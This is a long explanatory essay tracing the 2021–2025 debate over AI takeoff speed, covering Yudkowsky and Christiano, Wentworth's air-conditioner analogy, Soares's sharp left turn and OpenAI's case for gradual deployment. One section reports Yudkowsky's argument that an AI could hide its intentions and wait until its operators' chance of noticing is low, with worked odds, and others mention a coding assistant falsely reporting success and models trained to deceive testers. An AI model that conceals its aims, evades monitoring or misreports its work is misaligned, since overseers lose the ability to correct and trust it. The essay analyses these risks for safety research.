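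Yudkowsky asked why, if brain size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs had not become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been a smaller relative burden for them. He concluded that early humans already had better mental algorithms, which made extra brain tissue more useful. Christiano pointed to birds, which are clever with very small brains. He argued that evolution had failed to give most animals brains that good, so an animal's failure to become intelligent did not show that it could not have done so. Cotra noted that Yudkowsky had argued for improved algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major improvement between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require one there to the same degree.

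Yudkowsky then imagined an investor who wanted faster animals and could copy any species. The investor would have ignored humans for almost all of history, because people could not outrun a cheetah until they built vehicles. Investors might likewise fund factory robots and neglect the research that leads to general AI, since early general AI would perform poorly as a factory robot.

Christiano said this compared the wrong jobs. He cared about when AI could replace the engineers who design robots, not when it could work as a robot. Evolution offers no parallel because cheetahs have no engineers. AI that was only fairly good at engineering would already be extremely valuable, and he expected it years before AI that could take over. But he granted that human history looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast in one respect, how completely one species won.

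Human evolution shows that a few changes to a brain can have enormous consequences, but it is a single case and does not show which changes AI developers will find first. Yudkowsky said that if language models stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture, he would take this as a sign that humans differ from chimpanzees in kind. Christiano objected that developers had already made small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so people would have to agree on what counted as a new architecture.

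### Whether everyone will see it coming

Christiano also argued that if many companies invest heavily in the technology that leads to powerful AI, competition makes it unlikely that one of them will get far ahead with a cheap idea the rest have missed. Yudkowsky thought this assumed a world without secrets. He argued that inventors often succeed outside the areas that receive most of the money. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport, and the atomic bomb for a small part of military research. He thought somebody might spend a billion dollars on the right approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

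Christiano accepted that his view depended on this point. He expected any approach close to transforming the world to have far more people working on it than language models had in 2021. Aeroplanes mattered little until engineers had greatly improved on the first one, and by then aviation was becoming an industry. He called nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. Even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

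Rob Bensinger of MIRI questioned the use of such history in a later conversation with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. An undiscovered algorithm might exist that could reason about science as well as a person without much computing power. Whether it does is a fact about the physical world, and Bensinger did not see why the usual importance of innovations should be evidence either way. Past technologies are better evidence about how companies compete than about what algorithms remain to be found.

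The competition argument got a small test in November, when researchers published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first thought it might refute Christiano's view, because it seemed to leap past a system DeepMind had worked hard on. One estimate then put the improvement at about fourfold. Christiano replied that the previous two years had probably brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold step was not shocking. DeepMind soon published similar results. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the episode supported Christiano's view, though it concerned one narrow benchmark with little commercial value.

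### Regulation and the missing boom

Yudkowsky argued that even a very useful AI might not raise world output much if the law kept people from using it. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, so designing one in an hour would help little when approval took far longer. A car that could drive itself in 99% of situations was almost worthless on existing roads. It might be valuable in a new city built for such cars, but he did not expect anybody to get permission to build such a city. He thought AI would face the same barriers until it was powerful enough to get around governments.

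Christiano answered that housing and medicine were poor examples. He expected the early growth to come from factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and data centres. He thought some governments might block these, but probably not all. Cotra added that companies can use AI for research, logistics and chip design without selling anything to the public, and that Google was already using it to manage its own computing hardware.

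Christiano estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to reach trillions before AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky said that his model more or less ruled out a boom of that size. He found one version of Christiano's story more plausible than the rest, in which chipmaking quadrupled from 2.5% of the world economy. Total output would rise by less than 10%, but the extra computing power could directly help AI improve itself.

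Regulation also complicates the case for a slower takeoff. Christiano thought a fast takeoff was very likely if people wouldn't or couldn't use AI in AI research and then one day changed their minds. The unused ability would build up like an overhang. A rule against using AI in AI research might therefore allow more time for safety work while it lasts, but make the eventual transition more abrupt if somebody repeals or breaks it.

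### An AI that waits

Yudkowsky's most direct challenge to the idea of learning from weaker systems was that an AI's behaviour could change completely after a slight increase in its ability to hide what it is doing. He argued that an AI that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions will probably do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught. Once it is certain it can conceal everything, perhaps only two hours later, it is free to act.

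Suppose a hostile plan takes 100 steps and fails if the operators notice any of them. If they have a 5% chance of noticing each step, the plan has a 0.6% chance of success. At 1% per step, it has a 37% chance, and at 0.1%, a 90% chance. An AI that acts only when it will probably succeed would wait in the first two cases and act in the third. Even operators who watched it throughout would see no smaller rebellions first.

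The influence-seeking systems in Christiano's *What failure looks like* would wait in much the same way. Progress could therefore be as smooth as he forecast without producing the early failures people hoped to learn from. It would help if researchers could detect an AI's intentions before it acts, or test it in situations where it wrongly believes nobody is watching.

Yudkowsky did not think that people would respond well even to visible warning signs. He imagined an early AI that partly understood which actions its operators would dislike and avoided some of them. He expected most operators to be pleased that it had learned to behave. More careful ones might recognise the danger and stop to work on alignment, but he thought they would fail and somebody else would carry on. In that case a longer takeoff would not save anyone. At one point he imagined AI doubling world output over four years,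 as Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires, and concluded that everyone would still die.

### Covid-19 and the response to warnings

Christiano had written in his essay that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening" and people were probably already alarmed. Yudkowsky pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease came in fairly predictable waves that everyone could see, yet the American drug regulator still worked slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. In his view, politicians were alarmed but did not even discuss the measures that people worried about AI would have considered obvious.

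Yudkowsky added that this was an argument against assuming that people who see a danger will respond sensibly, not an argument about whether takeoff would be fast or slow. He thought Christiano had imagined a world full of people who reacted as Christiano himself would. He later made a similar point about investors. If they reliably foresaw profitable opportunities, companies would have had vaccine factories ready before the pandemic. Christiano's forecast of heavy early investment in the right kind of AI seemed to him to assume that investors had such foresight.

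That night Christiano discussed investment and regulation rather than the pandemic itself. He did say that things would probably be clearer in the last six months before a catastrophe, and that he cared a lot about those months. Yudkowsky replied that he was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice the obvious. In a comment under the transcript, Christiano granted that he often saw evidence for Yudkowsky's view, including people being "surprisingly unreasonable", but said he saw significantly more evidence against it.

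The pandemic is evidence against the assumption that a visible danger brings a good response, but it is weaker evidence about whether a slower danger is better. The first vaccines reached the public about a year after scientists identified the virus. They saved many lives because the pandemic was still going on, and would have come too late if all the deaths had happened in the first month. Slow and imperfect institutions may need extra time more than competent ones do, provided they can still recover from their early mistakes. Yudkowsky doubted that people would get that chance with AI.

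Christiano thought the danger depended little on takeoff speed. When Yudkowsky asked why he worried more about AI than about bioengineering, Christiano said that making AI systems share human aims was a hard problem and "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", though a fast takeoff would make it more useful to prepare in advance. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that, late in AI's development, he would think the state of alignment was bad, but he did not expect that to make him forecast a fast takeoff.

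### The Olympiad bet

Christiano repeatedly offered to bet on almost any question about AI, because he thought Yudkowsky was claiming credit for past surprises without having predicted them. Yudkowsky found it hard to name a bet because he thought they would both extend existing trends over the next few years, and their forecasts would differ clearly only near the end. But he was willing to predict that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to beating the best people at it.

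In the comments under the published transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The AI would have to be built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 contest and keep to that contest's time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano began at under 4% and raised this to under 8% after looking at past problems and the scores needed for gold. They staked their reputations as forecasters rather than money.

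In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, missing only the sixth, which was the hardest. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, so Yudkowsky had made the better forecast. The models had the same time as human contestants. The Olympiad's own markers graded DeepMind's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's.

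The AI gold medal should make people trust Yudkowsky's judgement somewhat more, but not hugely. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had considered it about twice as likely as Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should therefore now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only 52% to 48%.

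Gold also followed a close result in 2024, when DeepMind's systems finished one point short, although they needed up to three days for some problems. The companies that succeeded were also among the largest investors in AI, as Christiano's view would suggest. He had said in 2021 that AI might win gold well before it had a massive economic effect. He was wrong about how soon AI would master contest mathematics, but his error is compatible with fairly continuous progress.

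The medal is even weaker evidence about which takeoff would be safer, because it shows only how fast AI improved at mathematics. A more relevant bet would be on whether developers who found a dangerous fault in one system could keep it out of the next, stronger one. The other main bet Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed, on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, would not have tested this either.

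## 2022: Whether the extra time could be used

Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued mainly about how fast takeoff would be. In 2022 the debate shifted to what people would do with the extra time if takeoff was slow. In April, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argued that alignment researchers should take this into account when choosing their work.

He reasoned that in a fast takeoff, the risk of AI seizing control never becomes much more obvious than it already is, so people who worry about extinction will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in systems too weak to threaten anyone. For example, if a coding assistant reports success when its program doesn't work, its maker will lose customers. The company will pay engineers to fix the problem, even if those engineers have never thought about human extinction.

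Cotton-Barratt and Ord had also expected a slow takeoff to bring far more safety work, but mainly because the public would become concerned. Shlegeris expected much of it to come from industry. He concluded that early researchers should look for the parts of the problem that companies would neglect. Choosing a project this way depends partly on predicting what other people will notice, and when. For example, someone choosing in 2022 might expect companies to work hard on making chatbots follow instructions, because customers would pay for that. Companies would have less reason to study how to detect an AI that behaves well only while people are watching, at least until one caused trouble.

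### Problems that need an early start

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thought there was some truth in this, but he defended the simpler approach of picking a technical problem that needs solving and trying to solve it. Nobody knows how long alignment research will take. If it takes eleven years, even a slow takeoff lasting ten years would be too short. Adding researchers during takeoff may not speed up the work enough, since some of it has to happen in sequence, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord had acknowledged.

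A solution also has to reach every developer able to build a dangerous system, and each would have to understand and apply the safety methods. That could be slow, since scientists took decades to accept evolution and plate tectonics. Someone offered bias in machine learning as a more encouraging case, because researchers and policy-makers had agreed within about five years that it was a problem. Byrnes replied that they had agreed that bias was a concern but not on what to do about it. He wanted AI safety to become like bridge-building, with methods that everyone accepts and the law requires, and thought the work on bias was still far from that.

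Early research might also show whether developers should build a particular kind of AI at all. Byrnes pointed out that any proof that an approach to AI can never be safe would be much better to have while the approach was still a theory. Once anyone could download a nearly finished system, he saw no way to stop people from improving it.

He also thought that a way to make AI safe with little extra computing power or testing would help at either speed. In a fast takeoff, it would make a careful developer more likely to win the race, while in a slow one, many developers would have to adopt it. Perhaps every company will build a safe system if it takes 1% more computing power to train than an unsafe one, but few will if it takes a hundred times as much and three more years of testing. Finding such a method early could therefore be valuable even if industry later did most of the safety work.

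### The air conditioner with one hose

Shlegeris and Byrnes both assumed that a slow takeoff would make many problems visible. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the visible problems were the easy ones. His *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned From Air Conditioner Ratings* (2022) starts with a portable air conditioner that was apparently the top-rated new model on Amazon. It averaged 4.7 out of five stars, and only four of its 104 reviewers gave it one star.

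A single-hose air conditioner takes in air from the room, cools some of it and uses the rest to carry heat out through a hose in the window. This pushes air out of the house, so warm outdoor air leaks in to replace it. A second hose would avoid most of this by bringing in outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth found no review that mentioned the problem. Buyers thought the machine was working well because they could feel cold air in front of it.

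He concluded that people fix major problems only when they're obvious. He argued that more time doesn't help, because someone who hasn't noticed the warm air coming in won't start noticing it after a few years. Regulators, too, can act only on faults that are obvious to them. His other examples included donors who don't realise that their charities achieve little, and medical research, where he estimated that fewer than half of findings hold up when repeated.

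If a flaw in an ordinary product is bad enough, somebody will notice it. Wentworth thought advanced AI would be different because it would be far better at making things look good. If developers train a system on human judgements of what is good, it will learn to produce whatever people approve of, including things they approve of by mistake. Christiano had described something similar in *What failure looks like*. Wentworth went further and concluded that being able to learn by trial and error does not make alignment "importantly easier in slow-takeoff worlds".

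### How bad the air conditioner was

Many readers disputed the example itself. Christiano agreed that people can paper over alignment problems even when they have plenty of time, but thought Wentworth had exaggerated the flaw. The air leaving the hose is hotter than the air outdoors, so the machine removes more heat than the incoming air brings back. Christiano estimated the share of its cooling that it loses as

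> (outdoor temperature − room temperature) / (exhaust temperature − room temperature)

With 29°C outdoors, 21°C in the room and exhaust at 54°C, the loss is about a quarter. The exhaust turned out to be nearer 38°C, which doubles the loss. An energy-efficiency consultant then pointed out that some of the air the machine expels would have leaked out of the building anyway, which roughly halves the loss. The consultant also pointed out that damp outdoor air takes extra work to cool, which raises the loss by about half. Christiano and Wentworth settled on a loss of about 40%.

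Wentworth restated his claim in *Preregistration* (2022) and tested it in June by fitting a second hose, made of cardboard, to his own air conditioner. He had predicted that the gap between indoor and outdoor temperature would be at least 50% larger with two hoses. He reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) that it was only 10% larger with the fan on low and 19% larger with it on high. Christiano's prediction of 33–43% was also too high.

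However, the room had stayed about 7°C cooler than outdoors even with the machine off. When Wentworth measured cooling from that baseline, one hose cooled the room by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C, which matched his original guess of a factor of two. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had chosen it after seeing the results. He still thought a second hose costing at most $20 would obviously improve a machine costing $300 to $500.

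An engineer who had worked on other consumer products disagreed, arguing that a second hose might need a larger box, which could cost much more to ship, and that customers who wanted two hoses could already buy such a model. The engineer also read the data as showing that Wentworth's one-hose machine had cooled the room to a comfortable temperature. Wentworth replied that the second hose could be shipped separately, and that the extra cost was still small compared with the benefit.

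The American government's efficiency rating gives some support to each side. It takes the incoming air into account, so officials had noticed the flaw. But Wentworth found that the rating gives 80% of its weight to a test in which the air outdoors is less than two degrees warmer than the air indoors, when the flaw hardly matters, so the rating makes the problem look small. This is weak evidence that people fail to see problems, but better evidence for Yudkowsky's point about Covid-19, that seeing a problem doesn't guarantee a good response.

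### Whether AI developers are like shoppers

Specialists knew the air conditioner's flaw well, and Wentworth agreed that it should be obvious to them. He used it to suggest that if ordinary buyers miss some flaws, experts probably miss others that are harder to see. This is plausible but hard to support with examples, because somebody has already found any flaw he could name.

In the comments, he set out a simplified model in which a group of people can find 80% of a system's problems given enough time, but never the other 20%, because nobody in the group would think to ask the right questions. They find half of the findable problems in the first week, half of the rest in the next two weeks, half of what then remains in the next four, and so on. After 127 weeks they have found 79.4% of all the problems, and another fifty years would add almost nothing.

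Ege Erdil, one of the commenters, accepted that some problems might stay hidden forever, but saw no reason to expect people to find nearly all the others so quickly. Over fifty years, for example, visitors to the house might notice that the rooms far from the air conditioner were oddly hot. Similarly, the Romans linked malaria to bad air without knowing how people caught it. Erdil also objected to treating alignment researchers as typical shoppers, because they are specialists looking for faults.

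Wentworth's conclusion holds only if at least one of the problems that nobody finds is fatal. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, thought that people should give some probability to every fatal problem being findable, in which case extra time might help find the last of them. Wentworth answered that it would take "one hell of a miracle" for every fatal problem to be findable by trial and error.

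Wentworth hoped researchers could address hidden problems by developing mathematical tools for examining what happens inside an AI system. He agreed that more time would help with that, but doubted that they needed years of experiments on weaker AI. He and Davidson therefore disagreed less about the value of extra time than about the value of using it to work with increasingly capable systems.

Other readers questioned the premise that obvious problems mostly get solved. One pointed out that pandemics have been an obvious problem for thousands of years, yet some governments still allow research that makes viruses more dangerous. Wentworth called this a good example. If obvious problems also go unsolved, a slow takeoff might help with them, but only if people use the extra time.

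Another reader owned the same air conditioner, and it had cooled the whole flat by around ten degrees during a heatwave of about 40°C. This reader drew the opposite lesson, that an argument from basic physics can mislead until somebody tries the machine, so alignment researchers should experiment early and often. Someone objected that this works only when engineers can survive their failures, and that methods that seemed to work on weak systems might not fail until near superintelligence, when there would be no time to replace them.

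### Soares and the sharp left turn

That reply resembles an argument that Nate Soares of MIRI published on 15 June 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted that AI systems would at some point start working very well in areas far beyond their training. He called this a *sharp left turn* and expected that a system's alignment would fail to generalise along with its capabilities. In a follow-up post, he added that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had.

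Soares's main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for most of history what people wanted served that end reasonably well. Once they were clever enough to invent contraception, many chose to have fewer children. Similarly, a developer might spend five years training AI systems to do what their users intend, and each version might do so more reliably than the last. If Soares was right, that improvement would not show how a system would behave once it could develop new technology and reshape the world by itself.

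Wentworth argued that people would miss problems in weaker systems. If Soares was right, even solving the problems they did find would help less, because the solutions might stop working later. A longer takeoff would then help mainly if it gave people time to study the turn, or to see one coming and stop. LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, has a reference page called *Sharp Left Turn* that lists a September 2022 post whose title suggests that people may be able to see such turns coming.

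Soares said that he was summarising his view of the turn rather than arguing for it. His comparison with evolution is loose, because evolution could not detect contraception and correct what people wanted, as developers can try to do with an AI. A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise an AI and how much it will act on its own, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion.

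### Christiano on learning before the critical try

In June 2022, Christiano published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky held that people must align a dangerously powerful AI on the first critical try, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. Christiano agreed, but he thought Yudkowsky often treated this as if it meant that people could learn nothing useful from experiments and failures beforehand, which doesn't follow.

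Researchers can reproduce some failures on a small scale, for example by training a weak model to deceive its testers and seeing which methods catch it. Methods that fail this test probably won't work on a stronger model, so researchers can discard them. They can also study why the others work, though those may still fail later, as Soares warned. OpenAI later used a similar argument to defend releasing its systems in stages.

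Christiano admitted that experiments would not force anyone to solve alignment. A company can ignore a worrying result in a small model and keep building larger ones, whereas nobody can use a collapsed bridge until it is repaired. He thought this difference made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

Christiano also expected AI systems to help with alignment research before any of them could overpower humanity. People would have to judge that help, but he argued that in most fields checking work is much easier than producing it. The buyers of Wentworth's air conditioner, however, thought they had checked it and still missed its flaw. A researcher might likewise approve an AI's safety proposal because they don't know to look for the flaw in it. Christiano's argument is stronger for proposals that people can test or prove than for those they can judge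 only by how convincing they seem.

In his exchange with Davidson, Wentworth had also objected to relying on AI help. He expected AI to become good at the hard parts of alignment at about the same time as it became good at AI research in general, and by then an intelligence explosion would already have begun. Davidson replied that AI might speed up both kinds of work before that point. This would not be enough by itself, because if both went twice as fast, a year's alignment research and a year's progress towards superintelligence would each take six months. Davidson suggested that a leading company could assign more of its AI labour to alignment, or that AI might be more useful for alignment than for improving capabilities.

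### What two extra years might be worth

The value of a longer takeoff depends heavily on how many of the dangerous problems appear in weaker systems. Suppose an AI project has 100 faults, each either visible in weaker systems or hidden, and each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody fixes it. Researchers fix 40% of the visible faults in time in a short takeoff and 80% if they have two more years, but they never fix the hidden ones.

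| Share of faults visible in weaker systems | Faults left, short takeoff | Faults left, two extra years | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, short takeoff | Chance with two extra years | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 90 | 80 | 40% | 45% | 4 |
| Half | 80 | 60 | 45% | 55% | 10 |
| Nine-tenths | 64 | 28 | 53% | 75% | 23 |

The same two years are worth more than five times as much when nine-tenths of the faults are visible as when a quarter are. But the extra time can also bring new dangers, such as rivals catching up and cutting corners. In this example, the extra time is worth having if those dangers add less than about a 10% risk of catastrophe when a quarter of the faults are visible, 18% when half are, and 30% when nine-tenths are.

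If Soares is right, the gain is smaller even when most faults are visible. If half of the fixes stop working once the AI becomes much more capable, two extra years add about 9 percentage points in the bottom row instead of 23. If one of the hidden faults is certain to be fatal, as Wentworth feared, the extra years add nothing in any row.

Better theory would have the opposite effect. Suppose only 25 of the 100 faults are visible, but researchers use the two years to develop tools that also let them fix 20 of the 75 hidden ones. The gain then rises from 4 percentage points to 14.

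## 2023–2025: Developers argue for gradual deployment and a slow takeoff

Until 2023, most people who argued that a slow takeoff would be safer were researchers with little say over how fast AI advanced. In February of that year OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT three months earlier, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe" and used this idea to explain why the company was building and releasing AI so quickly, though critics thought it was a reason for the company to slow down.

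### OpenAI's argument

Altman observed that plans which look right in theory often turn out strangely in practice. OpenAI would therefore release weaker systems first, see how people used and misused them, and apply the lessons to stronger ones. The company calls this *iterative deployment*. It wanted to reduce the number of situations in which people have only one chance to get something right, the problem Yudkowsky had called the first critical try. If users trick a weak chatbot into writing fraudulent emails, for example, the damage is small and the company can train its next model to refuse.

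Altman also wanted society to have time to adapt. If AI advances gradually, people can try each system, businesses can adjust and lawmakers can write rules while mistakes still do little harm. He thought society might need this time even if researchers could solve technical alignment without slowing down. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), a clip from a talk, he said he was concerned about whether society could adapt fast enough. He thought people were more likely to overlook subtle dangers like this than cataclysmic ones.

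He expected the final stages of the transition to be fast even if the early ones were slow, because major changes might follow surprisingly quickly once AI could speed up its own development. He thought developers would therefore probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. He also suggested that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power they used for new models.

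In the most disputed passage, Altman sorted possible futures by whether human-level AI arrives soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" was an early arrival followed by a slow takeoff. He thought short timelines would make it easier for developers to coordinate and would leave a smaller overhang of computing power, which would make takeoff slower.

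For example, suppose human-level AI either arrives in 2030 and takes eight years to become superintelligent, or arrives in 2045 and takes a month. Superintelligence would arrive about seven years later on the second path. By Altman's reasoning, the first path may still be safer, because people would have eight years to work with very powerful systems instead of one month.

### The objection that early releases use up time

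In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared the post to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He argued that harmless chatbots can still do damage because the research behind them brings dangerous AI closer. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

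Alexander also thought OpenAI was releasing models faster than its own argument for gradual deployment supported. In his view, a company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, wait until researchers had learned everything they could from it, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. OpenAI did show some concern about the pace, since its report on GPT-4 described postponing the model's release to avoid speeding up the competition.

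He then tried to work out why a company worried about superintelligence might still hurry. One possible reason was a race. If careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can slow down by two years in total before they lose the lead. It makes sense to save that time until AI is nearly dangerous, when researchers will learn the most from studying it.

Another possible reason was to use up the easy improvements in algorithms. Alexander imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could study and perhaps get help from, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might be unable to control. If people had missed many easy ways to improve the software, the first AI could find them and quickly turn itself into the second. If people had already found most of them, the first AI would need much bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to buy in secret.

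The same delay would help if a frightening accident persuaded governments to act. Five years between the accident and the real danger would leave them time to respond usefully, but five months might not.

Alexander doubted all of this. DeepMind had once thought it was building a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted only months, so it had no two-year lead to save. The alignment researchers he had talked to said they already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. One told him that the case for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

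The plan also requires companies to become careful just as their products become most valuable. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Alexander asked who would judge that chance and who would decide which rivals qualified. He still welcomed Altman's post as an improvement on what OpenAI had been doing.

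Nate Soares, who had predicted that AI would take a "sharp left turn", made a different objection when Altman showed him a draft. He did not expect continual releases of weak systems to prevent situations in which people have only one chance, or to make the sudden change he predicted more gradual. He also pointed out that researchers can learn from a system without building a stronger one, for example by studying how it works inside. He thought that if AI had stopped improving in 2023, there would still have been many years of alignment work to do. Altman left the sentences about gradual change as they were.

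Altman partly answers this in his post, where he writes that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This supports building some strong models, but it does not show how often to build them. Suppose each new model has 20 serious faults, and researchers can fix 10 a year. They can keep up if the company releases a model every two years, but if it releases one every year, they fall 10 faults further behind each year, even though they learn something from every release.

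### A fuller case for hurrying

Altman had given his preferred quadrant only a few sentences. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) set out the strongest case they could find for it in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. Neither worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders, and neither fully accepted the conclusion. They thought the case deserved attention partly because a leading company seemed to be acting on it. It consists of four claims:

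1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
2. A slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it is worth giving up some early time to get more later.
4. People can get safely through a slow takeoff that begins soon.

To support the first claim, Hadshar and Lintz argued that developers will probably use each generation of AI to help align the next, such as using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This is more likely to work if the new model is only a little more capable than the old one, so continuity would help even if takeoff were fairly quick. They accepted that a slow takeoff would probably spread powerful AI among more developers, but thought short timelines would partly offset this by keeping the current leaders ahead.

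Hadshar and Lintz agreed that a slow takeoff starting late would be better than an equally slow one starting soon, because people would have more years to prepare. But they argued that a late takeoff was less likely to be slow. In 2023 a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. Later there might be more companies, including Chinese ones, and some might care less about safety, which would make it harder to agree to slow down during takeoff.

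Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improved each year. By 2026 the heads of several companies were discussing how to set the pace of AI development.

Hadshar and Lintz said they understood the fourth claim least well, because it depends on how hard alignment is. They suggested that leading developers might slow down once a test revealed a dangerous ability. Like Christiano, they argued that AI could help early with alignment research. They also cited Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, who thought language models were easier to align than he had once expected AI to be. A language model has already read a great deal about what people value, while an agent that learns everything from playing games knows little about it.

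### Whether hurrying reduces the overhang

The overhang argument depends on computing power getting cheaper while AI research stands still. In a later forum discussion, one commenter supposed that the price of computing power halves every two or three years. After twenty years, computing power would be about 256 times cheaper, and chips that had cost $7 trillion would cost about $27 billion. That hardware would be the kind of reserve Davidson had described. Developers who had used each improvement as it came would have a smaller reserve.

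Some readers of Altman's post objected that human-level AI could arrive early and still leave a large overhang. If a company built it for $10 billion at a time when it could raise $1 trillion, the company could then increase its computing power a hundredfold as fast as it could buy chips. If building the AI had cost $800 billion, the company would have had little room to expand. Short timelines therefore reduce the overhang only if the first human-level AI needs most of the computing power that anyone can get.

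Another commenter offered two thought experiments about how the arrival date of powerful AI affects takeoff speed. In the first, a century of progress in every field happens overnight. Powerful AI arrives the next day and takeoff is extremely fast, so an earlier arrival can make takeoff faster. In the second, everyone on Earth hibernates for twenty years. Nothing improves in the meantime, so takeoff eventually happens at the same speed as it would have without the delay. The effect of a delay therefore depends on which things improve before human-level AI arrives. If the supply of chips limits takeoff, someone who wants a slow takeoff should not try to increase that supply.

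In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, forecasts that takeoff will probably be slower if AI takes over AI research by the end of 2045 than if it does so soon. This seems to contradict Altman's forecast.

Both views could be right. If researchers try their hardest and still need until 2045, AI is probably difficult to build, and improving it further may be difficult too, so a late arrival would be a sign of a slow takeoff. But a company can't make AI harder to build by waiting. If it could have built human-level AI in 2030 and waited until 2045, takeoff might be faster because of the hardware built in the meantime. Forethought also expects China and the United States to be about equally likely to lead in 2045, which supports the worry about coordination. On the other hand, AI safety researchers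 would have had 20 more years to improve their understanding.

### Early months and late months

In 2023 people also argued about whether a ban on large training runs would create an overhang. Hadshar and Lintz thought it would, and a comment under their post illustrated the downside with numbers. If half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from better hardware, and a six-month ban stops progress in algorithms while hardware keeps improving, then better chips let developers make three months' worth of progress almost at once when the ban ends. So people get six more months with today's AI, but three fewer with more powerful AI.

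If an early month is worth *E* and a late month is worth *L*, the ban is worthwhile when 6*E* is greater than 3*L*, which means a late month has to be worth less than two early ones. More generally, if a share *h* of progress continues during a ban, a late month has to be worth less than 1/*h* early months, however long the ban lasts.

| Share of progress that continues during the ban | Late months lost to a six-month ban | Ban is worthwhile if a late month is worth less than |
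|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.5 | 4 early months |
| Half | 3 | 2 early months |
| Three-quarters | 4.5 | 1.3 early months |
| All | 6 | 1 early month |

Another commenter guessed that time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. If so, the six-month ban would gain six months before takeoff but lose takeoff time worth thirty such months. It would be worthwhile only if it shortened takeoff by less than 18 days. The researchers who told Alexander that they already had more than enough to study would presumably put the ratio much lower.

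However, the calculation assumes that the lost months come late. If the ban ends in 2024 and takeoff starts in 2034, developers catch up in 2024, and the three months they skip fall between two generations of chatbots. Each of those months is worth about as much as each of the six gained, so the ban is clearly worthwhile. If the ban comes just before takeoff, both the skipped months and the six extra ones are valuable.

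An early ban does more harm if its effects last until takeoff. Algorithms might still be less advanced than they would have been without the ban, leaving more improvements for an AI to discover quickly, as in Alexander's example of the two IQs. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many such improvements exist or whether developers would find them first.

Whether the ban is worthwhile also depends on what it covers. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that chipmaking relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so hardware progress might be easier to slow than software progress. If a ban on large training runs also halved hardware progress, only a quarter of overall progress would continue. The ban would then be worthwhile unless a late month was worth more than four early ones.

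Long bans carry another risk. One supporter of the overhang argument warned that if governments capped the size of training runs for a decade, a rogue developer who broke the rule could leap far ahead of everyone else. The same supporter thought it would be best to pause just before AI became dangerous, but nobody knows when that will be. The nearest practical approach was a policy like the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, under which a developer would pause after finding that it had crossed a danger line. Such a policy saves the delay for later, as OpenAI's argument recommends, but it works only if the developer's tests detect the danger in time.

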